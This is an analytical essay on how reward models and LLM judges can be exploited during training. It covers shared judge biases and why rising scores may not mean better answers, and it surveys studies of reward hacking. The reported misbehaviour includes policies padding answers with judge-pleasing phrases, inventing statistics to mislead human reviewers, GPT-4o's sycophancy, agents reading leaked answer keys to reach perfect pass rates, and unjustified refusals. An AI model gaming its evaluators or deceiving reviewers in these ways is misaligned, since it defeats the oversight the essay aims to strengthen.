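Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging removes when judges give scores instead of votes. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$'s error is a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$, with all the parts independent. For $k$ judges,

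$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}$$

$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge, and disagreement measures only those errors. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the scores are right. Penalising disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't correct an error that all the judges share.

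No analysis of a panel's scores alone can identify the bias that its judges share. Suppose five judges each add one point to answers with headings. Their scores would be the same if headings really made those answers one point better. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel or an additional assumption.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far selection can inflate a score. If the panel's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ answers overstates quality on average by at most

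$$\sqrt{2v \ln N}$$

apart from any constant error that affects every answer to the prompt. Take a total error variance of 1 for each judge, 0.4 of it shared. For the best of 32 answers, the bound is 2.63 with one judge, 1.90 with five and 1.67 with an unlimited number. Most of the possible benefit comes from the first few judges, and choosing from more answers raises the bound for a panel of any size.

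In the main experiment, five reward models chose among 32 answers that a very small model had written to school mathematics problems. Averaging all five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 compared with using one alone, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. The averaged panel chose a correct answer to 10% of the test problems, although at least one correct answer was available for about 37%. The small model rarely solved the problems, so these figures may not apply to stronger policies. The experiment also tested only selection among existing answers, while a policy in training can learn to write new ones that exploit errors the reward models share.

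Changing how the verdicts are combined has helped little so far. Afrin and Shihab compared the mean with alternatives including the lowest score and weights based on how the judges' errors were correlated, and none clearly chose better answers than the mean did. In Kohli's tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that accounted for correlated errors did help, but neither that study nor Kohli's used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

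## Why a rising score cannot show whether quality rose

Suppose a developer trains two policies with the same judge, which scores answers from 0 to 1. In both runs, the average judge score rises from 0.55 to 0.75. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise, so each score is roughly average true quality plus average bias:

| | True quality, before and after | Bias, before and after | Judge score, before and after |
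|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.75 |
| Run B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.75 |

The answers in Run A get much better and those in Run B don't improve at all. If quality in Run A and bias in Run B grow at the same pace, the two reward curves are identical. The developer has one equation with two unknowns:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

A rise of 0.20 would also fit a run in which quality fell by 0.10 and bias grew by 0.30.

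The other figures in a typical training report don't help much in judging whether quality rose. Scoring the policy on prompts held back from training can show whether it has memorised the training questions, but the same bias can inflate the scores of Run B's answers to new prompts. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved. Using more test prompts only makes the average judge score more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.02, which doesn't account for the judge's bias.

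*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case much like Run B. A language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an agent that reviewed legal documents, and a judge graded the agent's explanations. The rewritten prompt made the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases full of words that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Only the agent's prompt changed here, but training a policy's weights can exploit a judge in the same way.

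### Checking the judge before training

Developers can have people check the judge's verdicts before training starts. With a yes/no judge, they could then use its error rates to convert the pass rate into an estimate of the policy's accuracy $a$:

$$a = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones. If the pass rate rises from 55% to 75% during training, accuracy appears to rise from 50% to 83%. But if the policy has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 65% of the time, a 75% pass rate means accuracy is still 50%. The 83% estimate is wrong because the developer measured the 25% acceptance rate on answers from before training.

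Checking a judge on the untrained policy's answers can easily miss the weakness that training will exploit. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary answers but only 10% of answers containing a certain phrase. If 2% of the untrained policy's answers contain the phrase, a sample of 200 will include about four of them, and the judge's accuracy will be about 93%. If training raises that share to 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 44%.

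Zhou's experiment showed such a shift: an unchanged judge accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before. Gupta and Joshi summarise another example, in which the reward came from a majority vote among the policy's own answers instead of a judge. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Checking the judge is still worthwhile. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide, because one judge that Lyu and colleagues tested was more accurate than another on ordinary answers yet was exploited more often.

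Tuning the judge to match human labels can make the agreement rate misleading. In a second system, Wahi had a judge rate code from 1 to 5 and repeatedly revised its prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. With one prompt, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If its ratings on the 15 stayed the same, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

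Because the sample is so small, 12 matches out of 15 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. People had scored only those 15 directories. A model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the apparent drop may come from labelling errors. The experiment shows that the 80% figure deserved little confidence, but it doesn't cleanly measure overfitting.

### What agreement with people means

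Zheng and colleagues reported the best-known agreement figure in 2023. On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including pairs for which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers switched order. The 85% is based on 859 votes, compared with 1,343 when ties are included.

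Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that with the formula that Goel, Strüber and colleagues used to compare models: the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column below applies the formula to Zheng and colleagues' figures, using their chance rates for random verdicts:

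| Who is compared | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | Excluded | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two people | Excluded | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and a person | Included | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two people | Included | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

The 85% measures how often GPT-4 agrees with people, though it is often misread as the share of GPT-4's verdicts that are correct. Mistakes that GPT-4 and people share raise it. GPT-4 also doesn't necessarily judge better than people just because it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other (81%). If each person picks the majority's choice 90% of the time, two people will agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks it will agree with each person 90% of the time.

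A judge's agreement with people also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. GPT-4's agreement ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. The answers in a GRPO group are similar, so the lower end of that range is probably more relevant.

*Reliability without Validity* found a similar pattern in 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, their raw agreement with people was 79–85%, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure. But the kappa values apparently include ties, which the raw figures exclude. With a chance rate of one third, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, close to Zheng and colleagues' figure with ties included. So most of the gap probably comes from the treatment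 of ties. The gap is much smaller on RewardBench, where each pair has a definite winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.90.

Kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents for forbidden actions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly below zero for two rare kinds. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain a violation and the judge flags 10 others instead, the judge and the labels agree on 98% of answers. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01. The low kappa correctly reflects that the judge missed all 10 violations, but with so few cases, a handful of different verdicts could change it a lot.

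*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a judge can correlate strongly with human graders while being consistently stricter than they are. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) checks correlation first and then compares kappa values, using 0.801 between people as the baseline. In GRPO a constant difference in strictness cancels out, so correlation may be the more useful measure for training, though not for reporting how many answers pass.

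The average size of a judge's error can be misleading too. In an early version of Wahi's code-rating system, one revision accidentally deleted the judge's scoring instructions. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software replaced each missing rating with a 3. Because people's ratings were often near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. Kappa would have been zero, since a constant rating agrees with people's ratings only as often as chance predicts.

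None of these statistics shows how a judge will perform on different material. In a study reviewed by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. The statistics also don't show whether a policy could exploit the judge's errors, because random and systematic errors can give the same kappa.

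### Other judges and averages

A developer might next test the policy on a benchmark with a different judge. If three quarters of the growth in bias carries over to that judge, Run B's score will rise by 0.15, compared with 0.20 for Run A. Since gains often shrink on a new test, the smaller rise might not look suspicious. This explains how Liu and colleagues' policies could score so highly on Arena-Hard with answers written to manipulate a judge.

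Adding judges helps only if they make different errors. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. On those items, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Zheng and colleagues had already found that a benchmark with a judge could miss a large difference between models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on user conversations and tested it on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test:

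| Fine-tuning data | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| 4.8 million tokens | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| 370 million tokens | 6.00 | 47.1% |

The smaller dataset was enough to give the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly. The rise on MT-Bench may still reflect real improvement, because the original LLaMA wasn't trained for conversation. But anyone who looked only at the judge's scores would have thought the two fine-tuned models were equally good.

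Averaging over several benchmarks can hide a decline in one of them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training the 4-billion-parameter model with a weighted rubric raised its average on seven benchmarks by 6.4 points, but its accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test that uses no rubric, fell by 2.6 points. The same model's appropriateness score on HealthBench also fell by more than half.

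Averages over prompts can hide losses even when an answer key supplies the scores. Before training, a policy might solve two of ten problems 20% of the time and the other eight 75% of the time, then afterward never solve the two and solve the eight 80% of the time. Its average accuracy would be 64% both times. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote rewards in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Yue and Vance's policies likewise stopped answering questions about former states, with little effect on their overall scores.

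### Gains that held up

Scores from a judge used in training can also reflect real improvement. Gunjal and colleagues reported that training with rubrics gave a 7% relative gain over training with a plain score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. After training on about 20,000 science prompts, the policies from both of their rubric methods also beat the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and its standard instruction-tuned version. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten runs and shuffled the answer choices. Because a persuasive explanation can't raise a score based on an answer key, this is good evidence that the policy became better at choosing correct answers. It's weaker evidence that the explanations improved, since the test didn't grade them.

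Experts confirmed an improvement on a more open-ended task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric of ten criteria for each goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy, gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general rules, such as having no overlooked flaws. Because early runs produced much longer plans, the researchers penalised any plan over a strict length limit but did not limit the policy's reasoning beforehand.

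In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. The experts' judgments are much stronger evidence than a higher score from the training judge, and they show that even a policy's own starting model can provide a useful reward. The length limit and the general rules may have helped, since they address two of the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could assess only how promising the plans looked. For medical research and new preprints, the researchers relied on judgments from a panel of language models, which showed relative improvements of 12–22%.

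*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested directly whether a policy had exploited its judge. The policy was part of a system that writes answers from retrieved information. Two judges from other model families scored the answers with a reference answer but without the training rubric. They ranked the training methods in the same order as the original evaluation. The reference answers and the different model families make a shared bias less likely, though they don't rule it out.

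The results in *Autorubric* (2026) are harder to interpret. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, using a rubric judge and 402 prompts divided between training and validation. Scores rose most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the trained model still failed some criteria for content and factual accuracy. On IFEval, a separate test in which a program checks whether answers follow instructions, results stayed level or improved for eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall gain on that test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

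## Why human reviewers take the inflated score for improvement

Suppose a developer asks a colleague to review a training run in which the judge score has risen. The colleague reads a sample of answers from before and after training, alongside the judge's explanations, and decides whether the policy has improved. Reading the answers should help, because a person can notice things the score leaves out. But if the policy raised its score by writing longer and more confident answers, the colleague may like them for the same reasons the judge did.

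A small sample can also miss the problem. In Yue and Vance's test, someone who read the answers to 20 random questions would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing none of the 11 former-state capitals that Llama had previously gotten right.

### Preferences that people share with judges

People tend to believe a confident answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained factual errors, with instructions to look facts up online. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

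| Tone of the answers | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in half as many authoritative answers as cautious ones. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers and 20.3% of the cautious ones. They checked at most about 60 answers for each tone, so this difference could be chance, but the crowdworkers evidently missed most of the errors in both groups. The cautious answers seem to have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

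Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. That doesn't prove tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did.

First impressions may also affect how people check facts. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the facts in it hadn't changed. If a bad first impression caused this, a polished answer may lead people to report fewer errors.

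Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, set length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. An answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Crowdworkers, 20 people with master's degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that answer A beats answer B is

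$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Applying this formula to the published ratings gives the chance that a long answer with several errors beats a short, correct one:

| Who compared the answers | Several minor errors | Several major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 58% |
| People with master's degrees | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 21% |
| Claude-1 | 68% | 40% |

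The crowdworkers slightly preferred the longer answer even when it contained major errors. Both models preferred the longer answer when its errors were minor, so a crowdworker checking their verdicts would often have agreed with them. The graduates did better, though their figures come from only 200 comparisons across twelve kinds of answer. Overall, GPT-4 had the strongest preference for longer answers and the graduates had the weakest.

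Newer judges also tend to favour length somewhat more than people do. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 percentage points when the two answers were of similar length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer answers may have had better content, so these figures don't measure how biased either group was, but they suggest that people object to length mainly when the difference is large.

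Other studies had similar results. *Cheems* (2025), which collected preferences in Chinese, found that GPT-4o and people both tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but that people preferred the shorter one when the difference was too large. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. A reviewer would probably notice if a policy padded every answer to three times its old length, but might welcome answers that were a third longer.

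These preferences vary in strength. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias in human preference data, and limited influence from sentiment or politeness on their own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. According to research cited in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), people and language-model judges both favour signs of authority and attractive presentation. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, though, people chose flattering answers much less often than the chat models did, so a reviewer is more likely to catch a score inflated by flattery than one inflated by an appealing list.

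### Answers that become harder to check

A policy can also learn to write wrong answers whose mistakes are harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, the policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run their own tests.

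For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The researchers chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Neither task used a prompted language-model judge for the reward.

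The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or untrained policy.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved (percentage points) | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
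| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were right, so the rise in approval was mostly inflation. The last column covers only problems the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures are comparable. With the first reward model, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

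Reviewers tried as hard with the trained policy as with the untrained one. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of individual reviewers made more errors with the trained policy than with the untrained one.

Reviewers were misled partly because training changed the answers. Before training, an argument for a wrong option might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, made-up statistics convinced a reviewer that a wrong answer was right. The trained policy's programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the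 reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program.

When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the policies got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

Human reviewers shared those flaws, because the researchers had based the rewards on how people judge. The two-test reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. How far the result applies to a prompted judge depends on how many of its errors people share. A policy that learns to answer with a lone "{" may fool its judge but won't fool a human reviewer, whereas one that learns to invent statistics might fool both. Zhou's later experiment doesn't settle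 this, because it tested the policy's convincing wrong answers only on judges.

The time limits probably matter too. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the reviewers could only skim it and had to rely on the policy's argument. The policies were also small, with only 7 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with a prompted judge as the reward and different time limits would show how much each condition contributes.

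### Seeing the judge's verdict first

A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict before reading the answer may not form an independent opinion, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers who labelled data for subjective tasks. When they saw a language model's suggested labels, they often adopted them, and the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident.

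The researchers then used the labels to evaluate language models. The models appeared much more accurate against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The same could happen when a developer checks a judge. Suppose a reviewer working alone would disagree with the judge on 20% of answers, but adopts its verdict in half of those cases after seeing it. Measured agreement rises from 80% to 90%, although the judge hasn't changed.

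The judge's explanation may not help the reviewer much, because it usually supports the verdict whether or not the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave readers some judges' explanations without the question or the answers, and asked which answer each explanation favoured. Where the judge had disagreed with the human annotator, readers could identify the judge's choice from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's choice from 2%. So the explanations rarely hinted that the verdict might be wrong. But the readers never saw the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations would have persuaded them.

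People may even defend a choice they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants pick the better of two chatbot answers and justify their choice on the next page. Four times per participant, that page showed the rejected answer, labeled as their selection. Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, they praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

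This is only indirect evidence about anchoring. The page presented the choice as the participants' own and didn't show the two answers side by side, so the result may reflect poor memory as much as deference. Some justifications still matched the answer the participant had originally chosen.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites research in which earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own noisy ratings. That benefit depends on the earlier scores being informative. If training has inflated the judge's scores, a reviewer who adjusts towards them will tend to overrate the answers too.

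None of these experiments involved people reviewing a training run, so the claim that the judge's scores and explanations would sway such a reviewer is an inference. The labelling experiment makes it fairly plausible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review process didn't stop the release.

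Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and these generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy.

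The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

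Thumbs ratings were also one of the measures OpenAI used in its A/B tests. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, that bias would have raised both the reward and the test result. The good result was therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a good result from an independent measure.

OpenAI doesn't say that a language-model judge supplied any of the reward, so this isn't a documented case of a policy exploiting one. The explanation is also the company's early assessment, without figures or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. But reviewers of judge scores could easily face the decision it describes, in which a few people remark vaguely that the model feels slightly off, while an A/B test gives a number based on many users.

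Discounting such a remark may often be reasonable, because it carries little information if testers say something similar before most launches and most launches go well. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. It has since said it will give such testing more weight and block launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

### What careful review catches

People catch many inflated scores, especially when they know the subject and take their time. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared human and model graders on proofs that language models had written for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model graders (o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7) frequently gave points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning, so their scores were much higher than the human graders'.

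*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar disagreement over research papers. It selected 15 pairs in which model reviewers had scored a model-written paper far above a human-written one. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish that the human-written papers were better, but the result doesn't support the large gap in the scores. The study also found some real improvement when scores rose. In revised papers that a model reviewer scored higher, people found improvements on 81 of the 174 issues that changes to the text could have resolved.

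Some of the experiments on human bias also show the value of careful reading. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in ordinary answers at nearly five times the rate their crowdworkers did. In Wu and Aji's study, the graduates were much less impressed than the crowdworkers by long answers with major errors. The graduates spent only about two minutes on each pair, although their education may have mattered more than the time. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's unjustified refusals by reading answers, and a researcher at OpenAI noticed its models' creature words before the company measured them.

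A human reviewer also makes different errors from a judge. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. A person is therefore more likely than another judge to reject a verdict that judges share. But careless people also disagree with judges, so low agreement alone doesn't make a reviewer useful. The crowdworkers and graduates in Wu and Aji's study agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

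Hiding the score and which answer came from the trained policy prevents reviewers from being anchored by either, but it doesn't remove a preference for confident or detailed answers. Wen and colleagues' reviewers judged blind and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues note that developers can usually spot a badly trained model by reading a few examples, but that this may fail when training has made the errors convincing to people.

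Asking people to focus on accuracy doesn't always help either. When Wu and Aji repeated their comparison with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became noticeably better at penalising factual errors, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who first looked for specific errors gave overall ratings more closely related to the errors they had found. A checklist can make errors count for more in the final rating, but only if the reviewer finds them.

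More time might have kept Wen and colleagues' reviewers from being misled, but the researchers didn't test this. Three to five people with no time limit determined the benchmark's correct answer to each question about a passage, so careful readers can answer these questions. But those people hadn't seen a trained policy's argument for the wrong answer.

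## Tests that separate inflation from improvement

A test can separate inflation from improvement only if it uses information that didn't come from the training judge. The most direct source is a set of correct answers not used in training. For tasks without a single correct answer, people can label a sample of the policy's answers.

### Hidden answer keys and fresh labels

Once a hidden answer key like Zhou's exists, checking the policy against it takes little more work than generating the answers. The results can still mislead, because the program that compares the answers with the key makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that ran four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. If training leads the policy to write "1/2" instead of "0.5", measured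 accuracy may fall even though the answers are still right. Reading some of the rejected answers at each check would reveal this.

An answer key can also leak. In Wahi's prompt-optimisation work, agents found stored answer keys in their environment, and their measured pass rate was 100% when the true rate was 68%. Wahi now runs the agents where they can't reach the key, and adds test cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The key also leaks, more slowly, when a team keeps choosing the checkpoint that does best on the hidden questions. The final score will then be somewhat too high, because the key has influenced which policy the team keeps.

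Human labels work for essays and advice too, but they are expensive. If people label 200 answers from before training and 200 from after, and about half are good, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 800 labels from each set. Labelling should be blind, though that doesn't remove preferences that people share with the judge.

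### Correcting the pass rate

It is cheaper to label answers once and use the judge's error rates to correct its later pass rates. The formula for this, already given above, is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. With TPR (true-positive rate) for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and FPR for its false-positive rate, it reads

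$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Zhou's figures show how badly this can fail when the error rates are out of date. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the judge accepts every right answer. Before training, the judge passed 72% of answers and about 20% were right, which implies a false-positive rate of (0.72 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.65. After training, it passed 94%. With the old rate, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.94 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 83%, although the true figure was still 20%.

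New labels would fix the error rates, but the estimate can still become more sensitive to small changes in the pass rate. In one of Zhou's runs, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates shrank from 0.313 to 0.059 during training. The formula divides by that gap, so a change of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 3 points before training and 17 points after.

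Other teams have had milder versions of these problems. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 accuracy figures for judges, and 30 came out above 100%. The error rates used in the correction came from a full test set, while most of the figures covered easier parts of it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate on a film dataset was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. When a judge passes everything, no correction can recover the missed defects, because the formula gives an accuracy of 100% or more.

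A developer who sees an impossible value at least knows that something is wrong. The 83% in the example looks plausible, and it would please anyone hoping that the training had worked.

### Few human labels, many judge scores

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval to the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the judge has scored a very large number of answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

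$$\frac{(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people have labelled. The two kinds of label rarely matter equally. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten of each, estimating both error rates, and collecting more of whichever kind narrows the interval faster.

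Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat a = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled answers that people marked as right, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on all answers minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to make the variance small. Suppose people mark 21% of a sample as right, while the judge passes 90% of the sample and 94% of all answers. The sample may have been slightly worse than average, but with $\lambda$ at 0.125, the estimate rises only to 21.5%.

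The table compares three ways of using 200 randomly chosen labels. The margins of error, in percentage points, come from the methods' large-sample formulas, assuming an unlimited number of judge scores. The last two rows use the error rates from one of Zhou's runs.

| Judge | True accuracy | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5% of wrong and 95% of right answers | 50% | ±7 | ±3 | ±3 |
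| Zhou's judge before training (65.1% and 96.4%) | 20% | ±6 | ±19 | ±5 |
| Zhou's judge after training (90.6% and 96.5%) | 20% | ±6 | ±64 | ±6 |

With a good judge, either method makes 200 labels about as informative as 1,000. With Zhou's judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does no harm, because $\lambda$ shrinks when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the labels, but it saves almost no labels. Once training has exploited a judge, no formula can use its verdicts to reduce the number of labels needed by much.

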